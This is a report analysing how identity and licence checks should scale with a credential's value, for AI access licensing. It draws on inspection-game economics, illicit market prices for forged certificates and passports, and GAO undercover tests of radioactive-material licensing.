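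Risk in this sense differs from value, so a large transfer by a well-known pension fund may need less checking than a small one by a company with hidden owners. FATF also revises its examples of higher risk. Under changes that FATF (2025) describes, dealing with a customer remotely is an example only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions.

Levels like these rank credentials by how much proof they need. The amount of checking needed to deter a cheat depends instead on what he stands to gain and lose.

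### When cheating pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people commit a crime when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Inspectors cost money and a threat of punishment costs very little, so Becker advised combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of detection, according to the summary in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002).

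Suppose an applicant for a licence uses false papers. He gains g if nobody inspects them and pays a penalty P if somebody does. Call the chance of inspection p. If officials inspect before they issue the licence, catching him also denies him the gain, so cheating pays when

(1 − p)g > pP

which is the same as p < g/(g + P). If they inspect only after he has what he wanted, he keeps g either way, and cheating pays when g > pP.

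Suppose a forger stands to gain $10 million and faces a $5 million penalty. Officials who inspect beforehand can deter him by checking 67% of applications. Officials who inspect afterwards cannot deter him at all, because he keeps the gain and ends up $5 million ahead even if he is certain to be caught. Copied model weights and finished training runs are gains of this kind, since a fine does not undo them.

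### The inspection game

In Becker's condition, p is a number that the authorities set. In an inspection game, the inspector also weighs costs and benefits. Each inspection costs her k, and each false licence she misses causes the public a loss of L, which she counts as her own. We assume for now that an inspection always catches a fraud.

| | Applicant is honest | Applicant cheats |
|---|---|---|
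| Inspector checks | Inspector loses k; applicant gets 0 | Inspector loses k; applicant loses P |
| Inspector does not check | Inspector loses 0; applicant gets 0 | Inspector loses L; applicant gains g |

As long as k is smaller than L, neither side can keep to a fixed choice. If the inspector always checked, nobody would cheat and her checks would be wasted, but if she never checked, everyone would cheat and she would want to start. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

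The applicant is indifferent when (1 − p)g = pP, so the inspector checks with probability g/(g + P). If applicants cheat with probability q, the inspector is indifferent when the cost of a check equals the loss she expects from skipping it, or k = qL, so q = k/L.

The table below gives the inspection rate that would deter fraud if the penalty were $5 million. The last column instead gives the penalty that would deter fraud if officials inspected only one application in ten.

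| Gain from cheating | Share of applications to inspect at a $5 million penalty | Penalty needed if officials inspect one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 2% | $900,000 |
| $1 million | 17% | $9 million |
| $10 million | 67% | $90 million |
| $50 million | 91% | $450 million |
| $500 million | 99% | $4.5 billion |

When the law caps penalties, a regulator has to move from random checks to checking every case as the gain from cheating rises. If it already checks 99% of applications, skipping the remaining 1% saves almost nothing, and a cheat whose application is skipped gains $500 million.

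Real inspections also miss some frauds. If an inspection catches only a fraction d of them, the chance of getting caught is p × d, which can never exceed d. Even if officials inspect everyone, an inspection that catches 90% of frauds can only deter gains of up to nine times the penalty, or $45 million here. To deter a gain of $500 million, it would have to catch 99%. Past a certain value, more inspections cannot help, and officials need better ones or heavier penalties. This is an argument for using stepped proof rather than rising odds of inspection for the most valuable credentials.

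The two formulas also help to settle whether the amount of checking should depend on a licence's value to the applicant or on the harm a false one does. The inspection rate depends on the applicant's gain and penalty, not on the public loss, which determines how much cheating the inspector will tolerate. If an inspection costs $50,000, one applicant in 2,000 cheats when a false licence does $100 million of damage, and one in 200,000 when it does $10 billion.

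### Whether heavier penalties reduce fraud

The penalty does not appear in k/L. Tsebelis (1990) concluded from games of this kind that harsher penalties have no effect on the crime rate under a wide variety of conditions. If the penalty for a $10 million fraud doubles from $5 million to $10 million, the inspector checks 50% of applications instead of 67%, and applicants cheat as often as before. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reached the same result with two more elaborate models, in which penalties changed how the police behaved but not the crime rate.

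That conclusion depends on an inspector who has not committed to a strategy and checks only when checking benefits her. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, describe an alternative called inspector leadership, in which she announces a strategy first and commits to it. Suppose she announces that she will inspect 70% of applications at random. A cheat then has a 30% chance of gaining $10 million and a 70% chance of losing $5 million, an average loss of $500,000, so he is better off being honest.

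Commitment also lowers the inspector's costs. Inspections and fraud together cost her an average of k per application without a commitment, but only 0.7k with one, because there is no fraud and she pays only for inspections. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the result to an inspector who can make a limited number of visits over time. She commits to the same random schedule she would have followed without a commitment, and the other side obeys the rules as long as she has visits left.

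Under leadership, penalties matter again, because a heavier penalty lets the inspector deter fraud with fewer checks. But she must keep checking after fraud has stopped, when every inspection looks like a waste of money. A licensing office could make its promise to keep checking more believable by publishing how many inspections it carries out, or legislators could fix the rate by law. A promise to inspect every application is the easiest to monitor, because a single unchecked application breaks it.

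Tsebelis's critics Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also argued that police can commit to a policy, and that offenders often choose how far to break the law, not just whether to. Franckx examined a game with several degrees of compliance and an inspector who cannot commit to a policy. He found that small changes in fines leave the odds of each offence the same, as Tsebelis had argued, but that large changes can alter which offences people commit.

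In an invented example, a chip exporter can vet its buyers properly for $3 million a year, vet them half-heartedly for $1 million, or not vet them at all. The fine is $1.5 million for half-hearted vetting and $5 million for none. Even if an inspector comes every year, half-hearted vetting is cheapest, at $2.5 million including the fine, so the exporter will choose it and pay the fine. If both fines double, half-hearted vetting plus the fine comes to $4 million, and the exporter will vet properly at least some of the time. Legislators who set fines for AI companies would need to make partial compliance plus a fine cost more than full compliance.

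### Guards, police and reputations

Another way to stop an attack is to make it cost more than it brings in, without the threat of punishment. Budish (2025) shows in *Trust at Scale* how expensive this becomes as the stakes rise. He studies Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank or company to keep its record of payments. Anyone can help maintain the record by contributing computing power, and the system pays a reward for each "block" of payments, roughly every ten minutes. Someone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent payments and spend the same money twice.

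His argument has three steps. People join until their costs use up the reward, so Nc = R, where N is the amount of honest computing power, c is what a unit of it costs for the length of one block, and R is the reward per block. An attacker needs A times as much power as all the honest participants, with A greater than 1, for a period of t blocks. The attack is unprofitable only if its cost, ANct, exceeds its value V. Replacing Nc with R gives

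R > V/(At)

The reward for each block must therefore rise in proportion to the amount an attacker could steal. In Budish's base case, the cheapest attack costs as much as about 20 blocks' rewards, so each reward must be at least 5% of that amount. At 144 blocks a day, protecting the system against a $1 billion attack would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and protecting it against a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the whole world produced in 2023.

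Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank that relies entirely on guards. Someone who robs an ordinary bank has to overcome the guards and then the police, and then faces prison. The police can protect many banks as long as robbers do not attack them all at once, and courts deter people who never appear before a judge. Reputation also deters cheating, because a company that cheats its customers can lose years of future business. Law and reputation can therefore protect much more value at little extra cost.

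Bitcoin's specialised mining machines have little other use, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would also make the attacker's machines worthless. Budish estimates that this could make an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive, which may explain why nobody has yet attacked the largest cryptocurrencies in this way. But this protection depends on the currency being vulnerable to collapse, and it would not deter someone who wanted the currency to collapse.

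AI licensing mostly resembles the ordinary bank. The issuer knows who holds each licence and can revoke it, and courts can punish fraud. For an established cloud company, the penalty includes all the business it would lose along with its licence. If that comes to $10 billion, officials can deter a $500 million fraud by inspecting fewer than 5% of such companies' applications. A front company set up last month has almost nothing to lose, so officials would have to inspect every application it makes.

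This is a problem for any rule based only on the value of the credential, because two applicants for the same licence can need very different amounts of checking, depending on what each has at stake. Officials could narrow the gap by requiring a deposit that the applicant forfeits for fraud. A deposit of $500 million would bring the required inspection rate for a $500 million gain down to about 50%, but it would also exclude honest companies that could not raise the money.

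### How much a verifier should spend

Inspection games show how often to check, but they do not set a budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let T be the loss from a breach, weighted by the chance that somebody attempts one, and let v be the chance that an attempt succeeds without extra security. The expected loss is then vT. Spending z reduces the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the company should choose z to maximise

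(v − S(z, v))T − z

It should stop when another dollar of security would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending nothing leaves the risk unchanged, that a system with no weaknesses stays that way, and that each dollar reduces the risk by less than the last. They also assumed that enough money can bring the risk as close to zero as the company likes. For two families of functions that fit these assumptions, they proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

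The 37% limit does not hold for every function S that meets the model's assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, kept all of those assumptions and constructed cases in which the company should spend almost 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical condition about the smoothness of S, the figure came close to 100%. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 review of the model, mathematicians have since extended the original result to a wide range of other functions. Willemson also objects that there is no reason to think any of these functions describes a real system.

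One of Gordon and Loeb's functions is still useful for testing proportional spending. Let S = v/(1 + αz), with α set so that the first $2.5 million of spending halves the risk.

| Expected loss without extra security | Best amount to spend | As a share of expected loss | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0 | 0% | 100% |
| $10 million | $2.5 million | 25% | 50% |
| $100 million | $13.3 million | 13% | 16% |
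| $1 billion | $47.5 million | 5% | 5% |

When the expected loss rises a hundredfold, from $10 million to $1 billion, the best amount to spend rises only nineteenfold. A verifier who always spent 25% of the expected loss would spend $250 million to protect against the $1 billion loss, more than five times the best amount. For small losses, it is best to spend nothing on extra security.

In the model, the chance of an attempt is fixed, whereas real attackers are drawn to valuable targets and put off by strong defences. Willemson also points out that security spending can raise the attacker's costs, which the model leaves out. T covers only the company's own losses. A cloud provider that bore 1% of a $1 billion expected loss would spend $2.5 million on security when $47.5 million would best serve the public.

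A larger budget may not buy many more good checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to verify is becoming the scarce resource as AI takes over more of the work.

### Uncertain values, unreachable attackers and honest applicants

All these calculations need a figure for the credential's value, and officials may have the wrong one. If they believe a fraud is worth $10 million, they may feel safe inspecting 70% of applications. A cheat who stands to gain $500 million would then make $146.5 million on average. The value of an AI credential can change quickly, for example when a developer adds a new capability to a restricted model or when somebody releases a free model that is just as good. NIST advises agencies to reassess a service when its functions or the threats to it change. Officials can also inspect every application, which removes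 the need for an accurate figure for the gain.

Some attackers cannot be penalised, such as a foreign intelligence service or a smuggler in a country that will not extradite him. For them P is zero, and the formula gives an inspection rate of 100% however small the gain. They can also keep trying. If an inspection catches 95% of false applications, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

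Against these attackers, an AI licensing system is like Budish's bank with guards but no police, because the only deterrent left is the cost of each attempt. With a 5% chance of gaining $500 million, an attempt would have to cost more than $25 million to be unprofitable, and that figure rises in proportion to the gain.

Checks can reject honest applicants by mistake. The basic inspection game leaves this out and treats checking an honest applicant only as a waste of the inspector's time. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms, and a textbook chapter, *Inspector Leadership*, includes the point that both sides want to avoid them. Suppose 1,000 companies apply for access to a model, five of them with false papers. An inspection that catches 95% of the false applications and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest ones will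 stop about five frauds and turn away about 20 honest companies. If deterrence improves and only one applicant in 1,000 cheats, the same inspection will stop about one fraud and still turn away about 20 honest companies.

Banking regulators have dealt with this problem for years. FATF updated its guidance in 2025 to help people who cannot easily prove their identity, including those in poor, rural or unstable areas. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025) lists tiered checks among the tools the guidance recommends. The Royal Gazette reports that supervisors must now also ask whether institutions check too much because they do not fully understand the risk. AI providers could easily make the same mistake. A company that faces a large fine for admitting a fraudster, but loses only one small customer by refusing an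 honest applicant, will probably refuse too many applicants. New companies and researchers in countries with poor public records would be most likely to lose access.

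## Prices and volumes in markets for forged and stolen credentials

Officials need to know a credential's value before they can match their checks to that value. A banknote has its value printed on it, but for most other credentials the closest thing to a public figure is the price criminals charge. Researchers have collected such prices for software-signing certificates, COVID-19 vaccination certificates and passports. In each market, some credentials were worth more than others or became more valuable over time, so the prices offer a rough test of whether more valuable credentials attract more fraud.

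### What an illicit price shows

Most studies record the prices sellers advertise rather than the prices buyers pay, because sales take place in private. Many advertisers have nothing to sell and disappear with the buyer's money. If one seller asks $39 for a certificate and another asks $2,800, both may be running scams, so the average of the two prices means very little.

Even a completed sale shows only that the buyer thought the credential was worth at least the price and that the seller expected to obtain it for less. Suppose two credentials are each worth $10,000 to a criminal. Sellers can get one for $300 and the other, which has stricter vetting, for $3,000. If many sellers compete, prices will settle a little above those amounts. A seller with no competitors could charge close to $10,000 for either. So a high price can mean that a credential is valuable, that it is well protected,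 or that few people can supply it.

Sales figures help distinguish between these explanations. If the price rises and sales fall, the credential has probably become harder to get. If both rise, demand has probably grown. As with banknotes, sellers' total revenue is also a rough guide to counterfeiting pressure.

### Certificates for signing software

A code-signing certificate lets a software publisher sign its programs so that Windows can identify the publisher. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates after checking the publisher's identity. Malware developers want these certificates because signed malware is more likely to get past antivirus programs and Windows warnings. An extended validation (EV) certificate requires a stricter identity check than a standard one, and Windows trusts it from the start.

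In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) searched 28 forums, four general marketplaces and dozens of specialised sites, and found four leading sellers.

| Seller | Last seen on forums | Standard certificate | EV certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | May 2015 | $1,000 | Not offered |
| B | August 2017 | $350–500 | $2,500 |
| C | January 2017 | Not offered | $1,600, later $3,000 |
| D | August 2017 | $400, or $800 with a good reputation in Windows | Not offered |

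Seller B charged five to seven times as much for an EV certificate as for a standard one. EV certificates may cost more partly because they are more useful, and Windows requires them for critical software such as drivers. But a buyer who only wanted to avoid Windows' warnings could buy a standard certificate with an established reputation from seller D for $800. Kozák and colleagues point to stricter vetting, which limits the supply of EV certificates, as a reason for the higher price. Two of the four sellers did not offer them.

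The evidence of sales covers only standard certificates. Seller B opened an online shop in August 2017. The researchers recorded its stock every five minutes for 104 days and inferred 41 sales from the changes, worth $16,150, or about $57,000 a year. Certificates often sold within a day of coming into stock. The shop obtained EV certificates only to order, so the researchers could not tell from its stock whether anyone paid $2,500 for one.

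Kozák and colleagues also looked at how malware authors were getting their certificates. They collected 14,221 samples of correctly signed malware, which carried 1,163 different certificates. For 603 of these, a trusted timestamp showed when the malware was signed. About 45% of the 603 were used to sign malware within a month of issue. Certificates last one to three years, and thieves would presumably steal them at any point in that time, so the early peak suggests that criminals had obtained many of them directly from certificate authorities. An earlier study of malware from 2003 to 2014 had found mostly stolen certificates, so the trade seems to have moved from theft to fraudulent issuance.

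Five certificates in the malware probably came from seller B's shop. All five named British companies, which matched the seller's description of his certificates, and each was issued on a day when the shop added stock from the same authority. The researchers estimated the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0005%. The companies were young, some only about a month old. They may have been shell companies, or real ones that the seller impersonated.

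This shift probably happened because criminals were using up certificates faster. From 2016, certificate authorities had to investigate and revoke certificates promptly after a report of abuse, and Windows 10 had begun to track each certificate's reputation. Malware authors therefore needed a steady supply of new certificates, which theft could not guarantee. Sellers were not very worried about revocation, however, and told customers that it "takes ages". Stricter identity checks do not explain the shift, since fraudulent issuance means getting past those checks.

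The newest action against this trade targeted a much larger business. On 19 May 2026, Microsoft unsealed a lawsuit in New York against a group it calls Fox Tempest, which had sold signing services since at least May 2025. Customers uploaded malware for the group to sign and never held a certificate themselves. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group created more than 1,000 certificates through Microsoft's own signing service. The group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the identity checks and have the certificates issued fraudulently. It then diverted that access to its customers.

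Microsoft gives the group's prices as $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, with faster service at higher prices, although its screenshot of the order form shows slightly different sums. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that criminals did pay thousands of dollars for the service, and puts the group's proceeds in the millions. Even $2 million would be about 35 times what seller B's shop took in a year. The estimate comes from the company that brought the lawsuit, but only a very large error would bring the group's proceeds down to the level of seller B's.

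The prices were at least ten times those for standard certificates in 2017, but the products differ, as Fox Tempest's certificates were valid for only 72 hours. A thousand of them spread over a year would give the group eight or nine valid certificates at any one time. Short validity therefore increases the number of fraudulent certificates without necessarily increasing fraud, so a simple count would be misleading.

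Microsoft attributes the high prices to the service's value to attackers. The customers included ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment. One of them, which Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, has attacked schools and hospitals. For such a group, $9,000 is a small expense if signing makes an attack more likely to succeed. But the price also had to cover setting up hundreds of fraudulent accounts and replacing those Microsoft closed, so it partly reflects how hard Microsoft made the fraud.

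As Microsoft revoked certificates and strengthened its checks, Fox Tempest changed its infrastructure and then tried to move its customers to another company's signing service. If only one AI developer tightened its vetting, fraudsters could likewise move to a competitor with a similar model.

### Vaccination certificates before and after mandates

Governments made vaccination certificates more valuable during 2021. A certificate had few uses at the start of the year, but by the autumn people in many countries needed one to travel, eat in a restaurant or keep a job.

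*Vaccines and more* (Bracci, Nadini and colleagues, 2022) examined listings from 194 dark-web marketplaces, which people reach through software that hides their identity. It found 80 offers of fabricated proof of vaccination up to July 2021, priced from under $1 to $814. The first appeared on 15 February 2021, when airlines were urging governments to accept certificates for travel. The average price rose as more countries made certificates compulsory. This fits the claim that fraud increases with a credential's value, but 65 of the 80 listings were on a single marketplace, Hydra, which mainly served Russia and its neighbours. Bracci and colleagues had no data on purchases and suspected that some of the cheapest offers were scams.

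By October 2021, *COVID-19 vaccination certificates in the Darkweb* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2021) had found certificates on 17 marketplaces and in 10 independent shops. An earlier count, which ended in April, found them on five platforms. Some of the increase may come from the method, since Georgoulias and colleagues searched by hand and included independent shops. A smaller peer-reviewed study, *Illicit COVID-19 products online*, found 13 certificate listings, ranging from blank official cards to vaccination registrations with a working QR code.

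The announcement of a US vaccine mandate may have raised the price of fake vaccination cards and drawn in more sellers. In September 2021, President Biden announced that employers with at least 100 staff would have to require vaccination or weekly tests. According to IT-Online, the security company Check Point found that a fake US vaccination card cost $100 before the announcement and $200 after it. Check Point also counted about 10,000 sellers on the messaging service Telegram, up from 1,000 on 10 August.

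Global Security Mag's *Delta Variant Fuels Black Market for Fake Vaccination Certificates* reports the same company's earlier finding that the price of a fake card had fallen by half since March, even as the market grew. Supply had evidently grown faster than demand, and anyone who looked only at prices between March and August would have wrongly concluded that forgery was declining. The rise in September may have done little more than return prices to their spring level. Stateline's *Fake vaccine card sales have skyrocketed since Biden mandate* (2021) describes a market that mostly served bulk dealers on the dark web in January and was selling directly to consumers on Telegram by September.

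One criminal case allows a cleaner comparison because the seller and the product stayed the same. The Suffolk County District Attorney's *Amityville pediatric nurse practitioner indicted for selling forged COVID-19 vaccination cards* alleges that a clinic in New York State sold cards together with false entries in the state's immunisation database. Adults allegedly paid $220 in 2021 and $350 in 2022, a rise of 59%. A false entry for a child allegedly cost $85, though it was presumably about as much work. If the allegations are true, the clinic charged each group what it would pay, and its prices did reflect value.

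The cases also show how much more a genuine record cost than a forgery. Manhattan prosecutors alleged that a woman sold forged cards on Instagram for $200, and that for another $250 an accomplice would enter the buyer in the state database, according to Axios' *15 people charged over alleged fake COVID-19 vaccine card conspiracy* (2021). New York State Senate's *Instagram User @AntiVaxMomma Charged With Selling Fake Vaccine Cards* reports that the entry let the buyer get the state's digital vaccination pass. A buyer therefore paid $450 for roughly what the Suffolk clinic allegedly sold for $220 in the same year. Because prices differed so much between two sellers in one state, a single price is weak evidence of what a credential is worth.

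European certificates were harder to forge because each carried a digital signature made with the health authority's signing key. Official apps could check the signature and would reject a copy with an invented one. Most of the sellers that Georgoulias and colleagues studied therefore claimed to supply genuine certificates, either through hospital staff or by breaking into the systems that issued them. Other listings offered the codes of people who really had been vaccinated, and advised buyers to get a fake identity card in the same name. The signatures pushed the trade from forgery towards fraudulent issuance and theft, although a buyer using someone else's code might still need a forged identity card to pass a later check.

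Georgoulias and colleagues tested sellers' sample certificates with the official French and Danish apps, without buying any. One shop charged €250 and displayed valid certificates for people it said did not exist. Its promotional video showed more than 1,700 sales worth over $450,000. The average of about $265 per sale is plausible given the shop's group discounts, but the figures are the seller's own.

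A valid sample did not prove that a seller could deliver. One new seller, asking $405, displayed a certificate that passed both apps. The researchers traced it to a real person who had posted it online for professional reasons. The seller had apparently copied it to attract buyers.

Bribes may account for much of the price of a genuine certificate. Comparitech's *Anti-vaxxers are buying fake COVID vaccine passports on the dark web* describes a seller who was recruiting doctors. He offered 75% of the profits to whoever recorded the vaccination and would keep 15% himself. If the offer was real, the price depended heavily on how much a doctor wanted for risking their career. An issuer could raise that price by watching its staff more closely or punishing bribery more severely, without making the credential any more valuable.

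Some of the valid certificates might also have been signed with a stolen key. Georgoulias and colleagues found no seller who advertised one, but a recent forgery had raised the suspicion that a key had been stolen. An authority can revoke a stolen key, but this also invalidates the genuine certificates it signed with that key, so revocation is harder when more people rely on the key.

### Passports and the checks they can pass

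In the available price counts, the passports that let their holders enter the most countries are not the most expensive, so price does not follow this measure of value. *The cost of fake passports on dark net* (United Photo Press World, 2016) reports a comparison of prices on 13 dark-web sites, made in 2016 by the news site Vocativ. Danish passports had the highest top price, at $4,017, but ranked fourth for visa-free travel. British and American passports tied for first on travel but ranked fifth and thirteenth on price, with a top price of $2,057 for an American passport.

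Later counts show the same pattern. Comparitech looked at four marketplaces in September 2018, and Dark Reading's *For $14.71, You Can Buy A Passport Scan on the Dark Web* reports that the price of a scanned passport did not seem to depend on its scarcity or power. Australian scans were both the most common and the most expensive. NordVPN's *Inside the marketplace for stolen travel documents* found that Czech, Slovak and Lithuanian passports were the most expensive. In all these cases, news sites or consumer technology companies counted advertisements, and top prices are especially unreliable because a single ambitious seller can set them.

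The type of document made a much larger difference than the nationality.

| Document offered in 2018 | Average asking price |
|---|---|
| Scan of a passport | $14.71 |
| Scan with further proof, such as a selfie or utility bill | $61.27 |
| Counterfeit physical passport | $1,478 |
| Genuine physical passport | $13,567 |

Documents higher in the table can pass more demanding checks. A scan works only where nobody needs to handle the document. A good counterfeit may satisfy a person who looks at it. Keesing Technologies' *Cybermarket for forged identity documents* explains that sellers call a passport "original" if it has the standard security features and, they claim, is also listed in a national database. Such a passport should pass a border check. As with vaccination records, a credential that the issuer's files confirm costs far more than an imitation.

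This also helps explain why travel rights have so little influence on the price of scans. Someone who wants to open an account online cares about the value of the account and doesn't care how many countries the passport would let him enter. An AI company that accepts a photograph of a passport from a new customer is relying on a kind of document that cost about $15 in 2018.

The price of a genuine passport is the least certain figure in the table, because a scammer earns more by promising an expensive document than a cheap one. The number of listings is also an unreliable measure of supply. *Counterfeit Identity Documents on the Open and Dark Web* (2020) examined 1,648 products from August 2018 to December 2019, all from just 19 sellers.

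Prices for illicit visas may follow travel rights more closely. In older reporting from the Balkans, OCCRP's *What's Available on the Dark Side* found visas to Norway for €1,700 and to the United States and Canada for up to €8,000, with no guarantee that they were authentic. The American and Canadian visas may have cost more because buyers were keener to reach North America, because the visas were harder to obtain, or both. Some European visas came through embassy staff. One visa officially priced at €35 to €60 cost €900 on the illicit market, but the buyer did not need the usual documents or a visit to the embassy.

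### Whether AI has made forgery cheaper

The best documented case of AI forgery is OnlyFake, a website that sold images of identity documents. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) reports that the site's Ukrainian creator pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 of them. Bitdefender says the sales took place between 2021 and 2024. The site offered driving licences for all 50 US states and passports from about 56 other countries, and customers could choose an image that looked like a scan or a photograph. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes a service that let anyone produce realistic fakes with AI and later attracted North Koreans' attention.

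The creator of OnlyFake agreed to forfeit about $1.2 million. If that was everything the site earned, customers paid less than $120 per document on average. This limit is too loose to show whether AI had reduced the price. The $15 scans from 2018 are also a poor comparison, since many of them were copies of real people's passports, whereas OnlyFake made new ones. The case does show that one operator could offer documents from dozens of countries without learning how to print any of them.

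More recent prices are no easier to compare. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that dark-web sellers offer complete synthetic identities from $200, and that these can pass know-your-customer checks. A synthetic identity belongs to an invented person, usually with some real people's details mixed in. It costs more than the $61 package of 2018 but includes more, and $200 is again only an asking price. None of these figures tracks the price of the same document before and after AI tools became available, so they can't show whether AI has lowered the cost of a convincing fake, though that is plausible.

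The evidence on credential theft is weaker still. Microsoft says AI helped produce and refine the campaigns that spread Fox Tempest's signed malware. Some of that malware, including Lumma Stealer and Vidar, steals passwords. Microsoft does not estimate how much money or time AI saved the attackers, and criminals were running such campaigns before they had AI.

The US Department of Homeland Security is expanding its tests of remote identity verification technology to include AI-generated documents and faked video (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). US agencies and Congress are also promoting digital identities with cryptographic signatures. Kimery (2026), in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity*, links this push to AI fraud and large thefts of personal data. Checking for a signature would expose an AI-generated picture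 of a driving licence, however realistic, as it exposed imitation vaccination certificates in Europe.

It would do less against someone using a real person's stolen identity. Microsoft says its signing service already required applicants to pass detailed identity checks that followed the industry standard for verifiable credentials, which are digital credentials with signatures of this kind. Fox Tempest still obtained more than 1,000 certificates.

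## Undercover tests of a licensing system with graded checks

Investigators can test how well a licensing system would withstand a determined fraudster by attempting the fraud themselves. This gives better evidence than illicit prices, which are a poor guide. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has done this with licences for radioactive material and published the results in 2007, 2016 and 2022. Sellers must check a buyer's licence more thoroughly for more dangerous quantities, so these investigations are the closest thing to a real test of value-proportional verification.

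Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and industry uses it to find flaws in welds. Terrorists could also use it in a dirty bomb, which scatters it with ordinary explosives. A buyer therefore needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 "agreement states" that have taken over licensing from the NRC.

### Which licences sellers have to confirm

The NRC sorts radioactive material into five categories devised by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The category depends on how the quantity compares with the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone who handled it.

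| Category | Multiple of the smallest injurious amount | Must the seller confirm the licence with the regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Yes |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | No |
| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 | No |

Before shipping a category 1 or 2 quantity, a seller must contact the regulator that issued the licence or use the NRC's online License Verification System, which opened in 2013. The online system also checks that the buyer does not already hold more than the licence allows. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* puts these transfers at about 11,000 a year. For category 3, a copy of the buyer's licence is enough, though the seller can use other methods. The NRC tracks category 1 and 2 sources in a national register, but not category 3 sources.

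These categories measure the harm to someone who handles the material, not the damage a dirty bomb would do. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a bomb with a category 3 quantity could cause billions of dollars of damage and hundreds of deaths from evacuations. In 2019, an accident at the University of Washington involving less than a category 3 quantity cost $156 million, including cleanup.

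### Three investigations

Kutz, Aloise and Cooney described the first investigation to a Senate subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* (2007). Investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC for a licence and the other to an agreement state. The NRC's examiner telephoned with corrections to the application but never visited, and the licence arrived after about four weeks. The state's examiner said she would inspect the premises first, so the investigators withdrew that application. They then altered the NRC licence, which covered less than a category 3 quantity, and approached two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered a discount for a larger order. The investigators did not complete the orders, which together would have reached category 3.

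GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports a test of the site visits that the NRC had by then introduced for unknown applicants. Investigators set up three sham companies, rented a unit for each and applied for licences just below category 2. They left the units empty to see whether a visit would expose the companies. One regulator could not verify the safety officer's work history and asked for documents that the company did not have. Another insisted on seeing the equipment in place before granting a licence. In the third case, an official accepted promises that the company would build and staff the site later, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

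The NRC's own reviews had not indicated which regulator would fail. The regulator that granted the licence had been rated satisfactory in every area, while the one that insisted on seeing equipment had recently been under heightened oversight because of problems with its licensing staff.

The investigators sent the genuine licence to one seller and an altered version to another. Both agreed to sell, and the two orders together added up to a category 2 quantity. Neither seller had broken a rule. In the GAO interview *Licensing Dangerous Radioactive Materials* (2016), the official in charge blamed the regulatory process rather than the sellers.

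In the latest investigation, GAO forged the licence. Its shell companies bought a category 3 quantity from each of two American sellers and refused the deliveries, so the material never left the control of the sellers and shippers. A real buyer might have reached category 2 by combining such purchases. GAO also approached foreign sellers to test customs checks. A third order failed when one of these sellers asked the agreement state whether the licence was genuine, and the state alerted the FBI. The seller had no duty to ask, and it lost a sale by asking.

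| Published | Licence applications | Attempted purchases | What GAO asked the NRC to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2: one granted, one withdrawn | 2: both sellers agreed | Improve screening and consider mandatory site visits; supervise examiners; look for ways to prevent counterfeiting |
| 2016 | 3: one granted, two unsuccessful | 2: both sellers agreed | Track category 3 sources and licences centrally; make sellers confirm category 3 licences; consider security reviews for unknown applicants |
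| 2022 | None | 3: two delivered, one stopped | Make sellers confirm category 3 licences immediately; add security features to licences |

GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities in 2022, because the sellers would have had to confirm the licence. The NRC takes this to mean that GAO agrees the stricter checks are effective. They may well be, but nobody tested them.

### The NRC's replies and the failed rule

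The NRC responded to the first investigation by suspending part of its licensing programme and tightening its screening. It also played down the danger, comparing the radiation from the kind of dirty bomb GAO had in mind to a CAT scan (NRC 2007). After the 2016 test it retrained examiners, and in 2019 it strengthened its guidance on visits to unknown applicants, which satisfied one of GAO's recommendations. But NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* maintained that the rules themselves were adequate.

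In 2022 the NRC agreed that sellers should have to confirm category 3 licences. It could have ordered this at once but saw no sufficient basis for doing so, and chose the slower route of writing a new rule. *Proposed Rule* (Dorman, 2022) set out the staff's plan, which had separate remedies for sham companies and forged licences. An applicant would have to show, for instance by installing safety equipment, that it would use the material as stated. A seller of a category 3 quantity would have to confirm the buyer's licence within the seven days before the transfer. The staff estimated that the rule would have a net cost of $23.1 million but recommended it on qualitative grounds.

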